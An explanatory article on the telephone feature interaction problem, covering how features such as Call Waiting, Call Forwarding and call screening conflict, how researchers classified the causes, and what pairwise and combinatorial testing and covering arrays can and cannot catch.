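# The telephone feature interaction problem as a precedent for auditing systems built from many rules or components

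## What is a telephone feature, and when did feature interaction become a problem?

A telephone feature is an optional addition to ordinary calling, such as call waiting or call forwarding. Two features may each do exactly what their designers intended and still defeat or distort each other on the same call. Telephone companies were the first to run into this software engineering problem, before it was named the feature interaction problem, and a research field formed in the 1990s to predict and resolve it. The same problem faces anyone who has to vouch for a system whose parts other people checked one at a time, as is now the case with many AI systems.

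### The switch that made features possible

A telephone exchange, or switch, connects a caller's line to the line the caller wants to reach. For decades the rules for doing this were built into the wiring. Bell Laboratories (1965), AT&T's research arm, wrote in its house magazine that each circuit performed one specific operation, and that engineers often had to rework and rewire the circuits to change it. A switch design stayed current for ten to fifteen years, but the machines could run much longer, so engineers kept having to adapt old equipment to services nobody had foreseen.

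The solution was to put the call-handling rules in a stored program. After a trial at Morris, Illinois, in 1960, AT&T opened its first commercial computer-controlled switch, the No. 1 Electronic Switching System, at Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965. Its call-handling logic was stored on plug-in memory cards, which a technician could change to alter the logic.

This machine handled an ordinary call roughly as follows. Many times a second, the switch compared the current state of every line with the last state it had recorded. If a customer had lifted the receiver, the switch followed its program's instructions to send dial tone and then record the digits as they came in. Once the number was complete, the switch rang the other line if it was idle or sent the caller a busy tone if it was not. When the parties hung up, the switch disconnected the call and erased its temporary record of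 it.

That sequence, with nothing added, is the *base service*, which telephone engineers call plain old telephone service, or POTS. Many features change what happens when the line is busy.

From the start, two hundred selected customers at Succasunna tried five optional services, including abbreviated dialing and a way to add another person to a call. Each service added a sequence of actions to the program, and the customer started that sequence by dialing a short code or briefly pressing the switchhook. McSorley and Freeman, in AT&T's own history of the machine, recount that the governor of New Jersey used the "Add-On" service at the opening to bring the US Secretary of Commerce into a call with a local mayor. There were 475 such offices by 1974, serving almost six million lines. A Bell Laboratories summary, *1A Voice Storage System* (1982), lists Call Waiting, Call Forwarding, Three-Way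 Calling and Speed Calling among the services that followed, with Call Waiting the most popular.

Adding a service by changing program cards cost far less than rewiring, as Bell Laboratories pointed out, so companies had good reason to keep adding services.

### Features, services and the plus sign

Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, gives the most useful general picture. Zave, then a researcher at AT&T, defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A description of a system that engineers organize by features then has the form

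B + F1 + F2 + F3 + ...

where B describes the base service, each F describes one feature, and the plus sign stands for *composition*: the rule by which the parts go together into one running system. The plus sign is not arithmetic, and a designer has to choose what it means. It might mean that features act in a fixed order, or that only the highest-ranking feature acts when several could.

*Feature Modularity* (Atlee, 2015) quotes two definitions of a feature from Bellcore in 1992. Bellcore was the research company that the regional American telephone companies shared after the breakup of AT&T. In the first definition, a feature modifies or adds to a service and "does not stand on its own". In the second, it is "a tariffable unit", meaning something a telephone company can charge for. So the boundaries between features followed pricing as well as software design.

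Strictly, a *service* is larger than a feature and is what a customer subscribes to. In *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, Keck and Kuehn (1998) treat each supplementary service as a set of features. But the terms are used loosely, and in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) consider the distinction unimportant for studying interactions. Papers on "service interaction" and "feature interaction" are about the same problem.

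Five features come up again and again in this literature:

- **Call Waiting** sounds a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation and lets the subscriber put the first caller on hold to answer it.
- **Call Forwarding on Busy** sends an incoming call to another number, which the subscriber has set beforehand, whenever the subscriber's line is busy.
- **Originating Call Screening** blocks outgoing calls to any number on a list, such as numbers that parents do not want their children to dial.
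- **Three-Way Calling** lets a subscriber bring a third person into a conversation.
- **Voice Mail** takes a message when the subscriber's line is busy or nobody answers.

A single feature name could cover many variants. Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, counts 35 types of call forwarding on one model of switch, the DMS-100.

A *feature interaction* occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. The standard example is Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy. Both apply when a call reaches a busy line, and if one handles the call, the other does not do what its subscriber paid for.

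By definition, an interaction is not necessarily a fault. Zave insists on this, and complains that most of the literature is based on the opposite assumption. Suppose a subscriber has two features for handling a busy line, and the designer has given them priorities so that only the higher one acts. The lower one then stays idle in a situation where, according to its own description, it should act. This is an interaction, and the designer intended it. It comes entirely from the composition rule that the plus sign stands for, so someone who read both feature descriptions carefully but did not know that rule could not predict which feature would act.

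A *bad interaction* is one whose result is unwanted by somebody it affects. Zave accepts that the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective, but counts an interaction as bad whenever the features contradict each other, so that no behavior could satisfy both descriptions. One might judge the remaining cases against well-established principles that hold across the whole telephone system, but these are "few and far between".

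### When engineers noticed

Feature interaction was recognized as an important problem in telecommunications in the early 1980s, according to Zave's *About Feature Interaction*, although most papers on it date from the 1990s or later. The phrase itself "seems to have been introduced in 1983", when Bellcore published a comprehensive set of feature descriptions, according to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* by Areces, Bouma and de Rijke. They do not quote the passage, so the attribution is tentative.

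Other accounts give different dates. *Comprehensive approach to service interaction handling* (Kimbler, Capellmann and Velthuijsen, 1998) says switch makers had been dealing with the problem for over 20 years, which would date it back to the 1970s. *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) dates awareness of it only from the end of the 1980s. *Feature Interactions* (Dagstuhl, 2014), the summary of a research seminar in Germany, says the problem "became a crisis" for the industry in the late 1980s.

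These dates probably measure different things. A manufacturer's engineers could know for years that certain features needed special handling together, and deal with each case as it arose, without anybody outside the firm seeing a general problem. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Laboratories abstract, gives an example of this case-by-case work. Automatic Callback rings the caller back once a busy line comes free. A customer cannot use it on a busy line that has Call Waiting unless another call is already waiting, because a second caller to that line hears ringing instead of a busy signal. An engineer can work this out in a few minutes. The abstract recommends going through the existing features one by one in this way, but calls the job "a significant task" because there are so many.

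The general statement of the problem came in the same year, in "The feature interaction problem in telecommunications systems", a four-page conference paper by Bowen, Dworack, Chow, Griffeth, Herman and Lin. As Atlee summarizes it, feature interactions cause difficulty at every stage of development. When engineers write the requirements, they have to decide how the features should interact, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of features. Design introduces more interactions because features share devices and signals. Programmers have to work out how much code similar but not identical features can share. Testing takes longer because there is so much to test. A company that dealt with interactions only in testing would discover, late and expensively, decisions it should have made in the requirements.

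The first Feature Interaction Workshop met in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 1992, and by late 2002 there had been six. Atlee credits American telephone companies with getting researchers interested in the problem, and lists special issues of two engineering magazines in 1993 and a benchmark set of interactions in 1994.

### Why it became urgent

Features had been on sale for about a quarter of a century before the alarm came in 1989. In *Extending telecommunications systems* (1993), Griffeth and Lin, who had helped write the 1989 paper, give an explanation for this timing that seems right. Many features are simple, and finding the interactions between one particular pair can be easy, but the problem becomes difficult when a company has to add many new features fast.

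The traditional method of finding interactions could not keep up with that. British Telecommunications' patent application *Detecting service interactions in a telecommunications network* (1998) describes how engineers wrote feature specifications in English, then conducted a "walk through" on paper, checking the services step by step for problems. The application calls this time-consuming and never completely reliable. British Telecommunications was seeking a patent on an automated replacement, so it had a motive to criticize the old method, but its description of the method is plausible and fits the Bell Laboratories advice of 1989.

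A walk-through also works only if the engineers taking part know all the features, and this was ceasing to be true. Calder and colleagues note that different developers usually add features at different times, and that they develop and test them in isolation or with one particular service. Such a test can show that B + F1 works, but the customer may be running B + F1 + F2 + F3, and the people who tested F1 may never have heard of F3. Bredereke reported that telephone systems contained hundreds of features, and Atlee later reported more than a thousand in each.

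The industry's plan for the future, the *intelligent network*, made this worse. It was an international standard for adding services to the telephone system without rebuilding the switches. The 1989 Bell Laboratories abstract describes it as a set of capabilities for building services. Bredereke explains that the standard represents plain telephone service as a Basic Call Process, which passes through defined states. At certain states, if a trigger condition holds, the switch suspends the call and hands control to a separate service program. It does this at a *point of invocation*, and ordinary processing resumes at a *point of return* when the program has finished. For instance, a service that translates dialed numbers could take over after dialing, look up the real number and hand the call back.

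The attraction was speed, and the chance for companies other than the network operator to supply services. But developers had to attach every new service directly to the Basic Call Process and could not build one service on top of another. This independence let separate teams work without consulting each other, as intended, but it also meant that two services with overlapping effects might first run together on a customer's line. The designers anticipated this and included a component called the Feature Interaction Manager to handle interactions among the new services and between new and old ones. The standard does not specify how the manager should do this, leaving it to whoever built the equipment. According to the abstract of *A feature interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, the manager must also handle interactions with services that nobody has developed yet.

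Deregulation then brought in competitors. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, observe that competing businesses design their services on inconsistent assumptions and may release them without specifications. Without specifications, an engineer could not do the old walk-through.

### What it cost

Published figures for the cost of feature interactions are hard to find. Zave calls them a notorious source of "cost and schedule overruns". Kolberg and Magill write that creating a service was still very costly and slow, partly because of the testing it required, and that interactions "may substantially delay" deployment. British Telecommunications identifies a less obvious loss. If nobody resolves a conflict between two services, the company has to refuse to sell both to the same customer and loses the revenue. Atlee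 makes the strongest claim, that the work of detecting, analysing and resolving interactions "dominates the feature-development process". Zave, British Telecommunications and Atlee give no figures for these claims, and Kolberg and Magill do not name a service that was delayed.

Some of this silence may be commercial. For example, Bellcore's procedure for analyzing interactions and the tools that supported it were proprietary. The effort companies put into the problem is better evidence that it was expensive. From 1995, eight European network operators, including Deutsche Telekom, France Telecom and Telefonica, ran a two-year joint project devoted entirely to service interactions. Kimbler and colleagues believed it was the largest international project on the subject up to that time.

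## Why do features that work alone go wrong together?

Feature interactions caused telephone companies a great deal of work, but most of the standard examples are easy to follow using a single call. The simplest involves only one subscriber and one busy line.

### Two features for the same busy line

Bob subscribes to Call Waiting and to Call Forwarding on Busy, which he has set to forward calls to his secretary. He is talking to Alice when Carol calls. Because his line is busy, both features apply. If the switch forwards the call, Bob misses a call that Call Waiting should have told him about. If it sounds the Call Waiting tone and he ignores it, Carol never reaches the secretary. Calder and colleagues conclude that either choice fails to meet Bob's expectations. Bredereke, in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, points out that only one of the two features can control the call, and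 offers no resolution except to restrict the features.

Either feature would pass a test on its own. Call Waiting always sounds its tone on a line without forwarding, and forwarding always sends the second caller to the secretary on a line without Call Waiting. Each feature's description is correct as long as nothing else handles a busy line, but neither includes that condition.

### Forwarding conceals who is talking to whom

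Suppose now that Alice's line has Originating Call Screening, with Carol's number on the list, and that Bob's Call Forwarding on Busy sends his calls to Carol. When Alice dials Bob, the switch checks his number against her list and lets the call through. Bob's line is busy, so the switch forwards the call to Carol after the screening has finished, and Alice is connected to a number that the list was meant to block. If the switch had refused to forward the call, Bob's feature would have failed instead. Calder and colleagues consider such conflicts very difficult to detect, partly because the features may act at different stages of a call and in different places.

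Bredereke describes a version that needs only one telephone. A boy whose parents have blocked a number forwards his own line to that number, then dials his own number. His own number is not blocked, so the switch allows the call and forwards it to the blocked number.

An obvious repair is to reverse the order, so that the switch first works out where a call will end up and then checks that number against the list. This stops the boy, but Bredereke shows that it causes a problem for another customer, who has blocked all long-distance calls from his telephone and later wants to forward his calls to a friend he will visit in a neighboring town. Because the friend's number is long-distance, the switch blocks every incoming call. The customer meant the list to apply only to calls dialed on his telephone, and he expected incoming calls to reach him at his friend's.

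So neither order is right for everyone. Screening first lets through a call the parents wanted to stop, and forwarding first stops calls the traveler wanted to receive. Bredereke traces both failures to the term "called user". In plain telephone service, the number the caller dials and the line the caller reaches are the same. Forwarding separates them, but the unchanged screening feature still has a single rule that doesn't distinguish between them.

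Forwarding can also conceal the caller. In an example from Zave, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, and the forwarding feature replaces the caller's address with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for that leg of the call. Carol has Call Blocking, which refuses calls from a list of addresses that includes Alice's. When Alice calls Bob, the switch forwards the call with Bob's address, so Call Blocking finds no match and Carol's telephone rings. Alice may not have intended to evade the block, since she only dialed Bob.

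The rewritten address causes a different problem if Carol misses the call and uses Call Return, which dials the last caller. The feature calls Bob's address, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

Email has a similar problem. In another of Zave's examples, Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his real address behind an anonymous one. He then goes on vacation and turns on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real address, and the automatic reply goes directly to her from there, revealing who he is. Both features work as intended, but the reply does not go back through the remailer.

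### One signal with several meanings

Telephone users at the time could signal only with twelve buttons and a hook switch, so designers reused the same signals for different features. For example, Three-Way Calling and Call Waiting both use the "flash", a brief press of the hook switch. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) follows a subscriber named Nancy through each feature.

With Three-Way Calling, Nancy calls Greg and then flashes. This puts Greg on hold and gives her a dial tone, so she can call John. When John answers, she flashes again and all three can talk. If she flashes once more, the switch drops John.

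Nancy has Call Waiting and is talking to Greg when John calls. John hears ringing and Nancy hears a special tone. She flashes (briefly presses the hook switch), which puts Greg on hold and connects her to John. Each further flash switches her between Greg and John.

Suppose Nancy has both features. With Greg on hold and John on the line, she may well want to bring them into one conversation, but a flash only swaps them, even though she pays for a feature that would join them. During a three-way call, she probably wants Call Waiting to keep working, but a flash then drops John. Griffeth counts four meanings of a flash: get a dial tone for a new call, add a party, switch to the held call, or drop the last party added. The switch's software usually removes the ambiguity by turning one feature off while the other is active, so subscribers have to learn when each feature stops working.

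Timing can make the flash ambiguous even to a subscriber who has learned these rules. *A feature interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Bellcore's collection of examples, includes a case in which Alice is talking to Bob and decides to add a third person. Carol's call has just reached the switch and triggered Call Waiting, but the tone has not yet sounded. Alice flashes and expects a dial tone. The switch could treat the flash as the start of a three-way call or as an answer to Carol. A fixed ranking of the two features settles which one the switch chooses, but it does not help Alice. Bredereke explains in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* that if Call Waiting ranks higher, she finds herself connected to Carol without warning. Her only protection is to pause after every flash and listen for a dial tone.

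The # key has the same defect. Many credit-card calling services let a customer who has entered a card number and PIN make another call by pressing #. Aspen, a voice mail service in the benchmark, also uses the key. A subscriber who is away from home dials Aspen, listens to a prompt, presses # and enters a mailbox number and passcode. Suppose she places this call by credit card and, knowing the routine, presses # without waiting for the prompt. The credit-card feature intercepts the key and treats it as a request for a second call. She cannot tell when that feature stops interpreting her keys and starts passing them on.

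The calling-card service that Bredereke once used dealt with this by making customers hold # for at least two seconds. A long press works because it is in effect a new signal, but he adds that telephones could not supply enough new signals for all the services that needed them.

Signals from the switch to the customer can also have several meanings. Griffeth was surprised to realize that her telephone rang for three different reasons: somebody was calling, she had hung up with a call still on hold, or a busy line she was monitoring had become free. Her household often ran into the second case. Someone would listen to voice mail, hang up too briefly, and pick up again to call a friend. The switch treated the brief hang-up as a flash and put voice mail on hold. When the call to the friend ended, the telephone rang, and whoever answered it heard the voice mail menu.

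### Sorting the causes

The Bellcore benchmark, written by people from the telephone industry, has 22 numbered examples. Au and Atlee (1997) count 23 interactions in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* because they split the example of Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling in two. Besides the ambiguous flash, these two features have a conflict that a separate telephone key for every feature would not have solved. Each needs a piece of equipment called a "bridge" to support a second call, but the switch allots only one bridge to a line.

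In *A feature interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, Cameron, Griffeth and their co-authors sorted the examples by cause because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. They divided three broad classes of causes into twelve narrower ones.

In one class of interactions, an assumption that a feature depends on no longer holds. The assumption may concern naming, the availability of data, who administers what, who controls the call, or the signaling protocol. Three-Way Calling, for example, assumes that subscribers can put one person on hold, which they must do before calling another. In North America, the 911 feature takes away that control by preventing callers from putting the emergency operator on hold. Alice can therefore add 911 to a call with a friend in distress, but she can't add the friend if she calls 911 first.

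Another class is limited support from the network, either in the signals that customers' equipment can send or in what network components can tell each other. Bredereke gives an example that seems to fit here. A pizza chain advertises one number for all its branches, and the switch has to query a database to find the branch for the caller's area. Originating Call Screening also needs a query, to fetch its list. To prevent endless loops, a switch may allow only one query per call, in which case a household that subscribes to screening cannot get through to the pizza chain on that number.

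The remaining class covers problems of any distributed system, whose parts run in different places at the same time. Its causes are competition for resources, timing and race conditions, operations that can be interrupted halfway, features that run partly in one place and partly in another, and separate copies of a feature with different personal settings. In one of the benchmark's examples, Alice has called Bob while he was busy and set Automatic Callback to connect them when he is free. Bob hangs up and at the same moment uses Automatic Recall to return her call. Each feature detects that the other party is busy. Au and Atlee note that if both of them try again, the same thing may happen repeatedly.

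Zave's own list has eight common causes, with more emphasis on people and history. Some features are exceptions to more general ones. The people on a call may have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them. One condition may have several treatments. One feature may fill a role that another refers to. Designers may apply a protocol meant for two parties to many parties, or rely on technology that later changes. Features may need the same resource, such as the voice channel to a user. One signal may have more than one meaning.

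The five main examples fit the two lists roughly as follows.

| Example | Cause in the benchmark | Cause on Zave's list |
|---|---|---|
| Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy | Violated assumption about call control | Several treatments for one condition |
| Screening defeated by forwarding | Violated assumption about naming | One feature fills a role to which another refers |
| Flash in Three-Way Calling and Call Waiting | Limited signals from the customer's telephone | One signal with several meanings |
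| # in credit-card calling and voice mail | Limited signals from the customer's telephone | One signal with several meanings |
| Blocking defeated by a rewritten address | Violated assumption about naming | One feature fills a role to which another refers; conflicting goals |

The entries for the flash are certain, because the benchmark's description of that example begins with the limited signaling of customers' equipment. The other entries involve some judgment. Zave does not explain what she means by a role, but a natural reading is that forwarding determines who counts as the caller or the called party, and screening and blocking refer to that person. The busy line is the hardest to place in the benchmark's scheme, because it could also count as competition for a resource, the incoming call.

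The idea that problems with the same cause have the same solution fits these examples fairly well. More signals would help with both the flash and the # key. Common definitions of "caller" and "called user" that every feature had to use would help with both forwarding examples. Neither measure would help with Bob's busy line, where it is clear what has happened and the only question is which feature should handle it. This supports Bredereke's view that telephone companies faced several separate problems and that the name should be plural.

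Zave thinks internet telephony relieves only one of the eight causes on her list, the overloaded signals. Bredereke reports a similar result for Tina, a completely new telephone architecture from an international consortium. Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against Tina and found that several interactions were still possible, including loops of forwarded calls. Bredereke attributes the remaining interactions to violated assumptions or conflicting goals.

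### Interactions that somebody wants

Some interactions are deliberate, and removing them would make the system worse. In Zave's example, the features for a busy line are ranked, and only the highest-ranking one that applies will act. Because of this ranking, designers don't have to rewrite old features.

Suppose voice mail applies under condition E1, and the company now adds a forwarding feature that applies under condition E2 and ranks higher. Without the ranking rule, a designer would have to go back to voice mail and change its condition from E1 to

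E1 and not E2

and would have to change it again for the next feature of this kind. With the rule, the designer can leave voice mail alone, and the interaction between the two features is a by-product of that convenience. A ranking like this would also settle the conflict between Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy, though Bob would be content only if he agreed with the order.

Rewriting the caller's address defeated Carol's Call Blocking, but it can also make features depend on each other in a way the user wants. Zave describes a physician who calls patients from home. An identification feature replaces her home number with an address she uses only for her medical work, so her home number stays private and the patient sees a number he recognizes. If he calls back after she has gone out, her Find Me feature locates her, which it couldn't do if he had dialed her home number.

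People on the same call may also disagree about whether an interaction is bad. The boy who got around his parents' list was pleased with the result. Calling Number Delivery shows the caller's number to the person who answers, while an unlisted-number feature hides it. Bredereke observes that the two goals conflict, so the company can only weaken one of the features, for instance by displaying a meaningless string of ones. Either way, one person gets less than they asked for. Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000), in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, call such interactions "adversarial" and include cases where one person sets out to defeat another's features.

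Even where nobody disagrees, the right outcome can depend on facts that the switch does not have. In another example from Zave, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's telephone, because Bob is there and will answer it. But if Bob is on vacation, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is his secretary, the call should stop at Bob's telephone, where Alice is sitting. The forwarding settings are identical in both situations, so an engineer who examined only the settings could not tell whether forwarding the call from Bob to Carol was a good or bad interaction.

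### Where the fault lies

No part was defective in these examples. When Alice reached Carol through Bob, the screening feature had checked the number she dialed, Bob's forwarding had sent the call where he told it to, and the base service had connected the lines as instructed. The failure was in the assumption that if Alice has a connection to another user, the screening feature has checked that user's number. Au and Atlee wrote out this assumption as part of their work on detecting such conflicts automatically. It is always true when screening is the only feature, but once Bob forwards her call, Alice has a connection to Carol and the screening feature has checked only Bob's number.

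Engineers call an addition *non-monotonic* if it can make a previously true statement about the system false. Call forwarding is non-monotonic because, as Bredereke points out, it removes behavior as well as adding it. The switch connects callers to another number instead of the one they dialed. This changes what it means to call someone, so a test of call screening done before forwarding was added no longer covers the new system. The test would remain valid if later features only added behavior and left everything else unchanged.

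Some features go wrong together because users misunderstand the system, and what they don't know is mostly how features combine. Bredereke searched the benchmark for *mode confusions*, cases in which a system's behavior departs from the user's understanding of it, and found 12 of them in 8 of the 22 examples. Seven came from incorrect knowledge of the system, and four from overlooking a feature that did not seem relevant at the time, as Alice did when she planned a three-way call and forgot about Call Waiting. According to Griffeth, a subscriber has to learn the interactions within each collection of features as well as what each feature does, and a collection can be confusing even when the telephone and all its features are individually well designed.

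Plain telephone service can produce the same confusion without any added features. If someone picks up the receiver to make a call just as another call arrives, before the first ring, they find the caller already on the line. Bredereke quotes the benchmark's description of the call processing as "behaving just as it was designed to".

It is more reasonable to blame the specifications. Bredereke argues that if the requirements documents described the system completely, they would already contain every interaction, at least implicitly, and that hidden assumptions are one of the main causes of trouble. On this view, the designers of call screening should have stated whether their list applied to the number a customer dials or to the line the customer reaches. This is fair advice for whoever is responsible for the documents as a whole, but it is hard for the author of a single feature to follow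 because, as Bredereke notes, a new concept is difficult to understand fully while only one service uses it. Until some feature redirects calls, the number dialed and the line reached are the same, so a designer has no reason to choose between them. A tester could have noticed the omission only by turning on somebody else's forwarding.

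## How many interactions are possible, and is checking pairs enough?

Griffeth, who described the four meanings of the flash, also counted the interactions between pairs of eight common features: Automatic Recall, Call Waiting, Call Forwarding on Busy, Call Pick-Up, Calling Number Delivery, Selective Call Rejection, Three-Way Calling and 911. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had interactions that the industry had already specified. Some pairs had more than one, for a total of 37 interactions.

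This total leaves out interactions that nobody had yet noticed. But popular features tend to respond to the same few events, such as a call reaching a busy line, so two obscure features are probably less likely to interact than two popular ones.

Real switches had far more than eight features. Pomakis and Atlee (1996), in *Reachability Analysis of Feature Interactions*, report over 800 on the DMS-100, which makes at least 319,600 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, checking them all would take a full-time engineer more than 25 years. The number of pairs also depends on what counts as one feature. Atlee found 35 types of call forwarding on this switch. They form one pair with Call Waiting if they count as a single feature, but if they count separately, they form 35 pairs with Call Waiting and another 595 with each other.

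### The arithmetic

With n features, there are n ways to pick one and n − 1 ways to pick a second. This counts each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By the same reasoning, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Each feature can be on or off independently of the others, so there are 2^n configurations.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 256 |
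| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 | about 3 × 10^150 |
| 800 | 319,600 | 85,013,600 | about 7 × 10^240 |

Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triples by eight. Adding just one feature doubles the configurations.

For telephones even these figures are too low, because it also matters who has each feature. If both the caller and the person called can have any of Griffeth's eight features, there are 16 combinations of person and feature, and 120 pairs of these combinations. If the call can also be forwarded to a third person who can have the same features, there are 276 pairs. Some of these pairs are the same feature held by two people, which the simple formula leaves out. For example, two people who forward their calls to each other create a loop.

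The order in which features receive an input also matters. Pomakis and Atlee explain that when two active features respond to the same input, whichever gets it first may use it up or pass on an altered version. Each pair has two possible orders, and each triple has six. In their model of a switch, the most recently activated feature normally gets the input first, so the order can differ from one call to the next.

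Two features can also conflict when they act at different times. In Atlee's example, a car's cruise control accelerates just before its collision-avoidance feature brakes. To count such conflicts, an engineer first has to decide how far apart in time two actions can be and still conflict.

### Can three features conflict if no two of them do?

The *order of an interaction* is the smallest number of features needed to produce it. Bob's trouble with Call Waiting and Call Forwarding on Busy is a two-way interaction, because it disappears if he gives up either feature.

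An engineer who had checked every pair of features could ignore the triples if every three-way interaction contained a conflict between two of the features. Researchers discussed this at a contest for detection methods in 2000, and called three-way interactions "true" if they exist only when all three features are present. Kolberg and Magill, who wrote up the contest with two colleagues, denied that there were any, but did not prove it. In *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini prove that there are none in one kind of system.

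In this system, each feature is a rule with a condition and an action that makes certain facts true or false. A rule can act when its condition holds. Two features interact if, in a situation where both conditions hold, one feature's action makes the other's condition false, or performing the two actions in different orders leads to contradictory results.

Suppose three features interact. If one of them cannot act when its turn comes, the feature that acted just before it must have made its condition false, so those two features interact. If all three can act but two orders end in contradictory results, some fact is true at the end of one order and false at the end of the other. One feature must make that fact true and another must make it false, and these two conflict even without the third.

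Fantechi and colleagues give the example of a metro train with three features. One raises the fire alarm when a sensor detects smoke, another applies the emergency brake if the alarm goes off while the train is moving, and the third disables that brake in tunnels. Only the two brake features conflict when there is smoke in a tunnel, although all three seem to.

The proof helps an analyst more than a tester. An analyst can assume the alarm is on and then compare the two brake features. A tester who installed only those two features would have nothing to raise the alarm, so running the train through tunnels would not reveal the conflict.

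Fantechi and colleagues also describe two cases outside their proof. Three features may together need more memory than the system has, although any two of them fit. Or a program may contain a faulty line that the compiler includes only if a customer has selected three particular features. The researchers do not count the faulty line as a true interaction, since a tool could find it by examining the code with every feature switched on, but a tester who tried the features two at a time would miss it.

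Kawauchi and Ohta, in *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, examined 120 combinations from 12 services and detected 82 three-way interactions in 42 of the combinations. This does not settle whether checking pairs is enough, because some or all of the 82 might reduce to pairwise interactions under Fantechi and colleagues' definition.

### How many conditions real failures need

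Failure records give some idea of how much testers miss if they test only pairs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the number is two. A condition can be any setting or input value, so these figures are not strictly counts of features. A failure that needs only one condition is not an interaction.

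In 15 years of medical device recalls, testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions accounted for more than 70 percent of failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a NASA data system, 67 percent of failures needed one condition, 93 percent needed at most two, and 98 percent needed at most three (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*).

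Testing all pairs did worse on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It found over 80 percent of the bugs in two categories, but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

Later data sets fit the same pattern. SBA Research (2019) added more programs, including the MySQL database, and still found no failure that needed more than six conditions. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that testing pairs is not enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions.

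These records may make pair testing look better than it is. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough information to count the conditions, and the failures hardest to reproduce may well be among the other 233. A failure that needs seven conditions would also be rare, so users might never report it.

An experiment with deliberate faults avoids this problem because the experimenters know which faults exist. Researchers at Siemens made 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. When Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested them, pairs of values revealed 53 percent of the faults, and revealing all of them took combinations of up to five values.

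In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues studied interactions between features in four widely used programs. They looked for code in the Linux kernel that the compiler includes only for certain combinations of features, and for paths through BusyBox, a set of Unix utilities, that need several features. They also counted faults in the GCC compiler that appear only with certain combinations of options, and looked for combinations of features in Apache whose effect on speed differed from the sum of their separate effects.

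Apel and colleagues found interactions among three or more features in all four programs, and some Linux code depended on more than 30 features. High-order interactions that users could observe were rare. But the observable interactions came from GCC and Apache, where the study covered 171 and 9 features, compared with 9,102 in Linux and 792 in BusyBox. Having fewer features may partly explain why observable high-order interactions were rare. Apel and colleagues add that developers of mature programs may already have dealt with many interactions.

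### Testing every pair with eight configurations

Testing all the pairs takes less work than the count of 190 for 20 features suggests, because every configuration tests all 190 pairs in one setting or another. Each pair has four settings: both on, both off, and either one on without the other. A *covering array* is a table of configurations in which every setting of every pair appears at least once. With three features, four configurations are enough:

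| Configuration | Call Waiting | Call Forwarding | Three-Way Calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Eight configurations are enough to test every pair among 20 features in all four on/off combinations. All features are off in one configuration and on in another, so every pair is tested with both off and with both on. Each feature is on in exactly three of the remaining six, and no two features are on in the same three. This is possible because there are exactly 20 ways to choose three configurations out of six. Since any two features have different sets of three, each is on in at least one configuration where the other is off.

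Seven configurations would be too few, because they can cover only 15 features, while eight can cover 35. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) gives the number of features that N configurations can cover as the number of ways to choose N/2 items, rounded up, from N − 1. By this formula, 14 configurations cover all 319,600 pairs among 800 features. According to NIST, Kleitman and Spencer proved the smallest possible size of a table of configurations for pairs of on/off settings, but the smallest size is unknown for most other kinds of table.

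Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Kuhn and colleagues show that 13 of the 1,024 possible configurations of 10 on/off features are enough to cover every setting of every triple. For 20 parameters with five possible values each, their method needs 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all combinations of four. With 30 parameters, covering all combinations of four takes only 3,749 tests.

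### What those configurations miss

Three features have eight on/off settings, so the 1,140 triples among 20 features have 9,120 settings in total. The eight configurations described above cover 6,960 of these, or about three quarters. For example, some pairs of features are on together only when everything is on, so they are never tested together with a third feature off. Having everything on can also hide a conflict. If the highest-ranking feature handles every call to a busy line, two lower-ranking features that would have clashed never act.

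A tester also has to run a set of calls on each configuration, because some interactions appear only under certain conditions. Forwarding, for example, defeats Alice's call screening only when Bob's line is busy. The tester must also know what should happen on each call. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker ran 17,000 tests on the collision-avoidance module in a few minutes, but only after somebody had written a formal specification from which a program could work out the right results. The feature descriptions don't specify the right result when Bob's line is busy.

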